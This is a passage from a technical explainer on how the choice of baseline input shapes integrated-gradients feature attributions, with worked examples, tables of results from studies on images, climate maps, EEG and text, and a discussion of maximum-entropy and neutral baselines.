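# Choosing baseline inputs for integrated gradients and similar attribution methods

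## What is a baseline, and why does integrated gradients need one?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it as a method of feature attribution, which means working out how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. The features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. The method compares the input with a second input, called the baseline, and divides the difference between the network's two outputs among the input's features. The user has to supply the baseline, and different baselines can give quite different explanations of the same output.

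We can treat a network as a function f that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number, the score. In an image classifier, the numbers are pixel intensities, and the score might be the probability of the label "camera". A network with a thousand labels has a thousand scores, and each explanation covers one of them. Here x is the input being explained and x' is the baseline. An attribution is the share of the difference f(x) − f(x') assigned to one feature xᵢ. It has the same units as the score and is negative if the feature lowered the score.

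When people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Attributing a network's output to its inputs requires a similar comparison. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, liken this to the speed of a car, which means nothing until we decide what counts as standing still. But a network has no built-in way to represent a missing input, since a pixel must have some intensity and a column for blood pressure must hold some number. The baseline supplies the values that stand in for missing inputs.

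### Why the gradient at one point misleads

An obvious alternative that needs no baseline is to compute each feature's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere. In a deep network, it describes only how the score behaves very close to x, where the score may no longer change at all, which is usually called saturation.

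"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) includes a one-feature example. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an explanation based on that gradient gives the feature no credit, even though only that feature could have raised f(x) from 0 to 1.

Deleting features one at a time can miss important inputs, just as gradients can. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other input is enough to keep it at 1.

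Saturation is common in large networks too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on a photograph that it labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network had not needed them. They then scaled thirty random images from black to full brightness. The score levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient at full brightness is therefore measured where the score barely changes as the image gets brighter.

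### From one gradient to a path of gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the explained input. The construction starts with the straight line between them, x' + α(x − x'), where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the explained input). With a black image as the baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. At each point one takes the gradient for feature i, and the integral over α averages these gradients along the line. The average is a rate, in units of score per unit of feature. Multiplying it by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, the distance the feature has travelled, turns it into an amount of score:

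IGᵢ(x, x') = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the one-feature example, suppose the baseline is 0 and the explained input is 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the line between them and 0 along the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the score.

The choice of baseline matters partly because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives an attribution of exactly zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline value, however heavily the network relies on that feature. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the example of a blackbird image with a black baseline, where the bird's black pixels get zero attribution.

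Other curves between the same two points would also work, and each divides the score in its own way. Attribution methods that add up gradients along such a curve are called path methods. The straight line is the simplest choice, and the rest of this discussion uses it.

### Computing the integral

For most networks the integral has no closed form, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

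IGᵢ(x, x') ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ

For example, let f = x₁·x₂, with x = (2, 3) as the input being explained and (0, 0) as the baseline. The function rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, and integrated gradients divides that increase between x₁ and x₂. The points on the straight line from the baseline to the input are (2α, 3α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5 along the line, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 2α and averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

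With m steps, the sum gives each feature 3(1 + 1/m) instead of 3. A single step yields 6 and 6, for a total of 12, double the score. Twenty steps yield 3.15 each, and three hundred yield 3.01. The error halves whenever the number of steps doubles, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same rate for a variant of the method on synthetic data with 100 features. In this example, placing the points well helps more than adding points, since one gradient at the middle of the line gives exactly 3 and 3. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to graph networks built entirely from polynomial operations. For these networks, unlike ordinary ones, a fixed and known number of points, placed by the Gauss–Legendre rule, is guaranteed to make the integral exact.

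Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

The 2017 paper recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x') and using more steps if they disagree. This check is worth doing every time, but it tests only the total, and errors in individual features can cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) offers a rough illustration, though it credits routes through an image network rather than pixels. With a black baseline and 1,012 images, the gap in the total was below 1 per cent of the output difference even at the smallest number of steps. The list of top-ranked routes took more steps to settle, and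 at 64 steps it overlapped by more than 0.9 with the 512-step list for the vast majority of images.

### What the axioms settle

The 2017 paper's argument for integrated gradients depends mostly on three axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x'). Integrated gradients satisfies this because, as α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in score and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal.

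Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the ReLU example. The 2017 paper treats sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues supply a missing step by noting that this follows only because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives every unchanged feature zero attribution, so the changed feature must receive the whole score difference.

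Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they are implemented differently. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

All three axioms hold for any baseline, provided the gradient exists at almost every point on the line, so we cannot use them to tell a good baseline from a bad one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where the gradient condition fails. For the function max(x₁, x₂), with (1, 1) as the explained input and (0, 0) as the baseline, the gradient is undefined at every point on the line. A baseline with two unequal values avoids this problem.

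The uniqueness theorems don't help with choosing a baseline either. The 2017 paper argued that only path methods satisfy a certain list of axioms, and that among them only the straight-line path treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved several corrected versions with additional axioms. In all of these results, the user supplies the baseline, along with the input to be explained and the model. The theorems then single out a rule for dividing the change in output from baseline to input among the features.

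Another axiom undercuts the idea that zero is a natural default. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, require attributions to stay the same when a temperature feature switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom if the baseline is converted too. Using 0 as the baseline on both scales can violate it, because 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures.

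### One function, several baselines

In the earlier example, f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the baseline score at 0. The points on the line become (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by only 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The gradient for x₂ is 1 + α, which also averages 1.5, but x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is 4.5. The table adds two more baselines with a score of 0.

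| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Every row is correct and satisfies completeness. With the baseline (0, 0), both features start at zero and share the credit for the product equally. With (1, 0), x₁ starts halfway to its final value, so less of the rise is due to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the same function at (1, 1) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and also conclude that each answer is valid relative to its baseline.

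Requiring a score of zero at the baseline therefore does little to narrow down the attributions. Every baseline of the form (a, 0) scores zero and gives attributions of 1.5(2 − a) for x₁ and 1.5(2 + a) for x₂, so choosing a can produce any attribution for x₁, including a negative one when a is greater than 2. In a network with thousands of features, the inputs that score near zero are far more varied than the two axes in this example.

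### The original advice

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal of its own.

A near-zero baseline score makes the attributions easier to read. If f(x') is about 0, the attributions add up to about f(x), so one can treat them as a division of the score itself without mentioning the baseline. The baseline must also lack signal, because an input can score zero and still contain some. For example, one can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" drops to zero, but attributions measured from that image would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for images and, for text, zeros in place of the vectors that represent the words.

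This advice is sensible but leaves much to judgement. According to the paper, an image of random noise also lacks signal, though a black image may show edges more cleanly. The all-zero text vector is not a valid input to the network. Whether a value counts as "no signal" depends on what the feature means, which the function f does not specify. In the product example, (0, 0) is the natural choice if x₁ and x₂ are brightness levels, but (1, 0) is a better choice if x₁ is the speed of a machine that idles at 1.

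The paper also describes a natural baseline as one where the prediction is neutral, which is not always the same as a near-zero score. In a two-class model, a score near zero for "ill" means a near-certain prediction of "healthy".

### Expected Gradients and other methods that need a baseline

One response is to decline to pick a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

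EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ], with x' drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

In practice, one draws a baseline and a position on the line at random, computes the expression in brackets, and averages over many draws. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score of the baselines, which is a modified form of completeness. If D puts equal weight on (0, 0) and (1, 0), the attributions in the product example are 2.25 and 3.75. The user has to choose D instead of x'.

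Several neighbouring methods depend on a baseline in the same way:

- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the baseline and on the explained input, then passes the differences in each neuron's activity backwards, layer by layer, to the features.
- DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed with the average input as its baseline and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extended to a whole set of baselines, adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.
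- Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi analyse, switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and averages each feature's effect on the score over every possible order.

On the product function, Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as integrated gradients: 3 and 3 from (0, 0), and 1.5 and 4.5 from (1, 0). Switching to it would therefore still require choosing a baseline. A method can also use a baseline without stating it. Multiplying each feature by its gradient, a common shortcut that produced the earlier total of 12, amounts to a one-step version of integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it shows what the input is being compared with. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking themselves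 "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

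## What goes wrong with a fixed baseline such as a black image?

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) both use one by default and call this standard practice. A black image is easy to produce and shows no object. It is a fixed baseline, meaning the user chooses one rule in advance and applies it to every input they explain.

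Fixed baselines have two main weaknesses. They give zero attribution to features that match them, and they often start the path at an input unlike anything in the training data.

### Features that match the baseline

A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is 0. The same factor reduces the attribution of pixels close to their baseline values. With a black baseline and brightness running from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.05 has a factor one-twentieth as large as a white pixel's.

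*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale. When the baseline is black, the attributions do not highlight the whale's black parts.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a black object (x₁ = 0) and a white background (x₂ = 1), and a model computes how much a dark object stands out as f = x₂(1 − x₁). The score is 1, and it depends on both pixels, because brightening the object or darkening the background would lower it.

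| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution to dark object | Attribution to white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Most distant valid image (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a black object on a white background is explained with a black baseline, the object's pixels stay at 0 along the whole path, so the background receives all the attribution. A white baseline reverses this and gives all the attribution to the object. The model's score is zero for both baselines, and both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, so checking these two properties would not reveal that half the explanation is missing.

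Giving no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value makes sense only if that value means the feature is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline is supposed to represent missing features, which should get no credit, but their medical example shows how a baseline can fail to do this. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the high-risk prediction, even though such a reading would be fatal.

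### What each fixed baseline treats as missing

A black baseline uses black to represent missing pixels, so it gives dark objects little or no attribution and favours bright regions, which are farthest from black. A white baseline has the opposite bias, favouring dark objects over pale ones. Any other single colour causes the same problem for objects close to that colour.

"Use zeros" is also ambiguous, because software often standardises inputs before they reach the network, subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out, an input of all zeros then represents the mean. Someone who passes zeros to such a network may believe the baseline is black when it is a mid-tone.

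The training mean treats a missing feature as a typical one. This makes sense for a table of measurements, where the attributions show which departures from the average mattered, but it hides features close to their average and favours unusual values. For images, the mean can be calculated in more than one way. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists eleven simple ways to remove an image's meaning. It distinguishes the average colour of the whole dataset from that of the individual image, and also includes the median.

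Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline represents missing information as a loss of fine detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi and found it intuitive, because people also feel that information is missing when they look at a blurred photograph. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes. Clear sky and smooth skin therefore get little attribution, while edges and textures get a lot. The user must also choose how strongly to blur. After a light blur, the network may still recognise the object, which makes f(x') high and leaves little of the score to divide among the pixels. A very heavy blur brings the baseline close to a single colour.

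A uniform noise baseline draws every pixel at random from the valid range, so that a missing pixel could have had any value. It doesn't systematically hide any colour, but it hides individual pixels by chance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, about one in ten mid-grey pixels will be within 0.05 of its baseline value. A second draw hides different pixels, which changes the attribution map. Noise is also mildly biased towards extremes, because the average distance to the baseline is 0.5 for a black or white pixel and 0.25 for a mid-grey one.

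Gaussian noise baselines come in two forms that people easily confuse. Sturmfels and colleagues centre the noise on the explained input, so the baseline is a grainy copy of it. With a small spread, the copy keeps most of the original information, and the differences xᵢ − x'ᵢ are small and random. They treat noise with a very large spread, clipped to the valid range, as equivalent to uniform noise. The other form centres the noise on a fixed value such as the training mean. Both forms usually draw neighbouring pixels independently, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike.

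The most distant valid input avoids blindness. It replaces each pixel with the farther end of the range, so bright pixels become black and dark ones white, and every pixel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5. However, this baseline is a negative of the explained input, so the outline of the object may remain visible in it. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image does not represent missing information. The difference from the baseline, which multiplies the averaged gradient, is also twice as large for black and white pixels as for mid-grey ones.

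### Paths through unfamiliar inputs

The second weakness is that the points between the baseline and the explained input can be unlike the training data, and there the network's output and gradient can vary widely without raising the training error. Two networks could agree on every real photograph and still have different gradients on nearly black copies of one, and integrated gradients would then explain the same prediction differently. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because it covers only networks that agree on every possible input.

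Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models, and that explanations measured from such an implausible point have little relevance. They raise the same objection to uniform noise, which the network has also never seen. They think the method needs a baseline that is both consistent across all inputs and close to the data, and that such a baseline may not exist.

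The damage this does depends on where along the path the score changes. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the path for Inception V4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The score for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so the large gradients were concentrated near the baseline. Much of the attribution therefore came from the darkest copies of the photograph, which are least like the training images.

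Myana and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern when they averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. The score stayed flat near the baseline, rose quickly, then levelled off. They regard the gradient spikes in the two flat stretches as mostly noise, but plain integrated gradients still adds them to the total. The completeness check may not reveal this because it tests only the total.

A realistic baseline reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The midpoint between two real photographs looks like a double exposure, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that such blends fall outside the training distribution unless one makes a strange assumption about its shape. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the same can happen with weather states, where a straight line between two physically possible states can pass through impossible ones. A blurred baseline is less prone to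 this problem because every point on its path is the same photograph with some of the detail restored.

### What the comparisons found

Sturmfels and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images using several baselines, with a random ranking of pixels as a control. They then ran deletion tests, which replace the pixels ranked most important and measure how far the model's score falls. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training data beat most alternatives. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones.

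That last result suggests that a baseline has an advantage when the test represents missing pixels the same way it does. The researchers wondered whether a uniform noise baseline would likewise do better in a test that replaced pixels with noise, and they did not name a best baseline. In another version of the test, they removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines then performed about equally, and only slightly better than chance, possibly because the main object in a photograph tends to be in the middle.

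Goh and colleagues compared black and noise baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked regions with random noise and measured the area under the classifier's score as it fell, where lower is better. On DenseNet121, a black baseline gave 23.63 and a single noise image gave 21.51. On ResNet152, the figures were 22.87 and 21.05. Averaging over 20 noise images made the maps smoother but hardly improved these figures. Noise clearly beat black here, but the test also used noise to delete the pixels, so it may have favoured the noise baseline.

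Kim and colleagues more recently tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. They used plain integrated gradients and two methods that replace its straight-line path with another. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, while spectral integrated gradients brings in the broad structure of the image before the detail. Their score, DiffID, is the model's average confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, minus its average confidence as they are removed in that order, so higher is better.

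| Method | Black | Training mean | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

With plain integrated gradients, black scores far worse than the other two baselines, and blur scores nearly twice as high as black. Changing the baseline from black to the mean also improves the score more than keeping black and switching to the guided path. However, any score of this kind depends on what the test puts in place of a removed pixel.

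In the other two rows, the guided method does best with the mean and the spectral method does best with black, so blur may not be a better baseline in general. The spectral method may not need a blurred baseline because its path first builds up a rough version of the image, passing through something like a blurred copy even when it starts at black. If so, much of the benefit of a blurred baseline comes from a better path. Kim and colleagues similarly explain the wide range in the first row by noting that a straight-line path depends entirely on the difference between baseline and input.

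Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines on two classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101, using their own variant of integrated gradients. Black, white, a random colour, the mean and the median all gave similar results, with pixel-ranking scores within about 4 per cent of those for black. Their variant divides each change in the classifier's score according to the squared gradients and omits the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still receive credit. The results therefore do not show that colour is unimportant in plain integrated gradients. If anything, they suggest that the omitted factor causes much of the sensitivity to colour.

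Noise had different effects on the two classifiers. In an insertion test, where higher is better, uniform noise raised the score from 0.591 to 0.618 on EVA-02 but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 on ResNet101. Gaussian noise cut the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object's outline from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101. A ranking of baselines from one network may therefore not hold for another, even when both classify the same kind of photograph.

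### Data with no natural zero

A baseline of zero at least means black in a photograph, but in many other kinds of data, zero is an arbitrary point on a scale or a state that never occurs.

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on simulated maps of yearly temperature from 1850 to 2100. The network uses a single map to estimate that year's global mean temperature with random variation, such as El Niño, averaged out. For one simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, and the researchers explained this estimate with four baselines.

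| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with most of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | A broad band from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
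| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

A baseline map of zeros compares the input with an Earth at 0°C everywhere, a comparison few climate scientists would want. No such map appears in the training or test data. With this baseline, almost no attribution goes to places where the yearly mean is close to 0°C. The Himalayas receive large attributions with the 1850–1880 baseline but small ones with zeros, so a user who tried only the default zero baseline would have missed them.

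Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers have less need for several baselines because the classes already provide the comparison, and that one baseline without signal should be enough. The image results above cast some doubt on this, since baselines that all seem to lack signal can score very differently.

The mean is not always a safe replacement for zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* studies a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations for a simple chaotic flow. The system's states form a butterfly shape with two lobes. The point (0, 0, 0) lies off this shape, so the system never reaches it. The mean lies between the lobes, and the system may not be able to reach it either. Similarly, a machine that either idles or runs at full speed never operates at its average speed.

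Blindness to values near the baseline also occurs outside images, as in the Lorenz system. Near the centre of the butterfly, a small push can send the system into the other lobe, and the network's gradients are largest there. But with the mean as the baseline, integrated gradients gives all three variables little importance in this region, where two of them are close to their baseline values. The paper considers this right, since a variable near its mean does little to move the forecast away from the average. That is reasonable for explaining why a forecast is unusual, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which measurement most needs to be accurate.

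Recordings of brain activity (EEG) raise a similar difficulty. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to detect depression from 19 scalp electrodes in 140 adults, half of them patients. They describe two baselines: zeros, to represent the absence of a signal, and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its rhythms, so it is a reasonable choice if the network should be using those rhythms. The zero baseline is less clear. They standardised each channel, so zeros represent a flat line at the average voltage, which in a real recording could mean a loose electrode. A real signal also crosses its average many times a second, and with this baseline the attribution is zero at each crossing.

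Šarčević and Frid report that the ranking of electrodes stayed much the same when they changed the baseline. This is mildly encouraging, but they first averaged the attributions over time and over people, which would smooth away the gaps where the signal crosses the baseline. In their results section, they also describe the comparison as between zero and a baseline specific to each person, so it is unclear how well the noise baseline did.

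Text is harder still, because words have no numerical scale. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and integrated gradients works on those numbers. There are three common candidates for a missing word:

- The zero embedding, which the 2017 paper suggested, is simple and works with any model, but zero has no special meaning in most embedding spaces.
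- The padding token fills up short texts so that all inputs have the same length. Models normally ignore it, so they may never have learned what to do with it in the place of a real word.
- The mask token stands for a hidden word in models such as BERT, which learn by guessing hidden words. This is the closest of the three to a true "missing" value, but many models have no such token, and those that do rarely see a text made up entirely of masks.

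Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible reference. A paraphrase has the advantage of being real text, but it keeps most of the meaning, so attributions computed against it can explain only the effect of the wording.

Whichever baseline is used for text, the straight line from its embedding to a real word's embedding passes through points that represent no word. Kim and colleagues compared integrated gradients with multiplying each input by its gradient, which uses no intermediate points, but they did not compare text baselines. Integrated gradients had the higher DiffID score in three of four tests on film reviews. In the fourth, with the largest model, it scored 0.162, while multiplying by the gradient scored 0.195.

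## Should the baseline be an input on which the model is undecided?

A black image contains nothing a person would recognise, but a model may still classify it confidently. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones, where black is one of the two classes. Tan distinguishes baselines that are uninformative to people, to the dataset and to the model. Black, zero and noise baselines are based on human intuition, and the training mean is based on the dataset. Tan argues that the baseline should be uninformative to the model because integrated gradients explains the model.

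The proposal is to use a baseline that gives a neutral prediction, regardless of what the input looks like, so that the attributions explain how the model's output differs from neutral. This makes most sense when someone bases a decision on the output. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define the neutral value as the threshold at which the user's decision changes. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.8. With a baseline that scores 0.5, the attributions add up to 0.3, the margin by which the applicant qualified. With an all-zero baseline that happened to score 0.1, they would add up to 0.7, of which 0.4 would account for the rise to the threshold.

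### Undecided is not the same as uninformed

A model can be undecided because the input contains no evidence or because it contains conflicting evidence. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might score 0.5 for each, even though it contains a lot of information about both.

A model with no evidence may also favour one class. If 2 per cent of patients in the training data have a disease, the best prediction for a patient we know nothing about is 0.02, which is close to a certain "healthy". Suppose the model gives a patient a score of 0.3, and the clinic refers anyone above 0.1. With a baseline that scores 0.02, the average outcome, the attributions total +0.28 and explain why this patient is at more risk than most. A baseline at the clinic's threshold gives a total of +0.2, which explains the referral. A baseline at even odds gives −0.2, which explains why the patient is probably healthy. Each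 of these baselines could be called neutral, so the user has to decide which comparison matters.

### The maximum entropy baseline

Tan measures indecision by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when each of C classes has probability 1/C. The maximum entropy baseline is an input that maximizes H. To find one, the user starts from an input and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise H. The search does not use the input being explained, so the same baseline works for all of the model's predictions. A simpler version gives all pixels the same value, so the user searches over only one number.

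Tan first tried this on small artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Tan trained a network that classified the tables perfectly, then tested baselines across the whole valid range. The attributions were most accurate at roughly the baseline where the entropy peaked.

No correct explanation is known for handwritten digits, so Tan compared the attributions with a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods. In two networks, the baseline pixel value whose attributions agreed best with the vote was almost the same as the value where entropy peaked. In two others, whose peaks lay well away from zero, the best value shifted in the same direction as the peak but matched it less closely. This may explain why a baseline of zeros often works, since the entropy in some networks happens to peak near zero. But the evidence is fairly weak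 because integrated gradients was one of the 17 methods.

Tan also ran a deletion test on 10,000 digits and 1,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. Each baseline's score was how much less certain the prediction became, so higher scores are better.

| Baseline | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | Photographs, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
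| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The version with free pixels performs clearly best on the first network, worse than zeros on the second and just behind Gaussian noise on the photographs. These results are less impressive than they look, because the test fills removed pixels with the maximum entropy baseline's values and then measures entropy, which that baseline maximises. Tan chose this design because other fillings, such as black, can leave the model with information after every pixel has been removed. That is a fair criticism of ordinary deletion tests, but Tan's test is no less biased.

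### Many inputs are neutral

A model usually has many neutral inputs, just as it usually has many inputs with near-zero scores. A uniform prediction over ten digits imposes nine conditions on the 784 pixels of an image, which typically leaves a 775-dimensional set of neutral images. The entropy search can find different images in this set depending on where it starts.

A small lending model shows how much this matters. Its score is the log-odds of repayment, 2 × income − debt, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent probability of repayment. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 scores 4, a probability of about 98 per cent. All four baselines in the table are neutral, with a score of 0, so the attributions from each add up to 4.

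| Baseline (income, debt) | Description | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Average applicant | 6 | −2 |
| (1, 2) | Same debt as the applicant | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | Same income as the applicant | 0 | 4 |
| (1.4, 2.8) | Nearest neutral input | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The applicant's debt counts against them in the first row, makes no difference in the second and helps them in the other two. Supporters of neutral baselines recognise this problem and add a second rule to choose among the candidates.

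Izzo and colleagues set each feature that raises the score to its p-th percentile in the data, and each feature that lowers the score to its (100 − p)-th percentile. This gives the least favourable applicant possible at p = 0 and the most favourable at p = 100. The score rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum as p increases, so it must equal the threshold at some value of p. If income and debt both follow a standard normal distribution, that value is 50, which gives the average applicant in the first row.

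This works well for a single-layer network. In a deeper one, a feature may raise the score for some inputs and lower it for others, so the method has to work backwards through the layers and find a separate baseline for each unit it reaches in the first hidden layer. The computation needed for this search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

Izzo and colleagues tested the rule on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card defaults. They replaced the most important features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. Baselines drawn from the data did best on the artificial sets, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit records. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of baseline ranked features equally well. The main reason to prefer the neutral baseline is therefore its link to the decision threshold.

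### Informed Baseline Search

The nearest neutral input, in the last row of the table, is the choice that Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They want a baseline that lies on the decision boundary (the set of inputs where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5), falls within the range of the data, and is as close as possible to the explained input. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, first collects points on the boundary:

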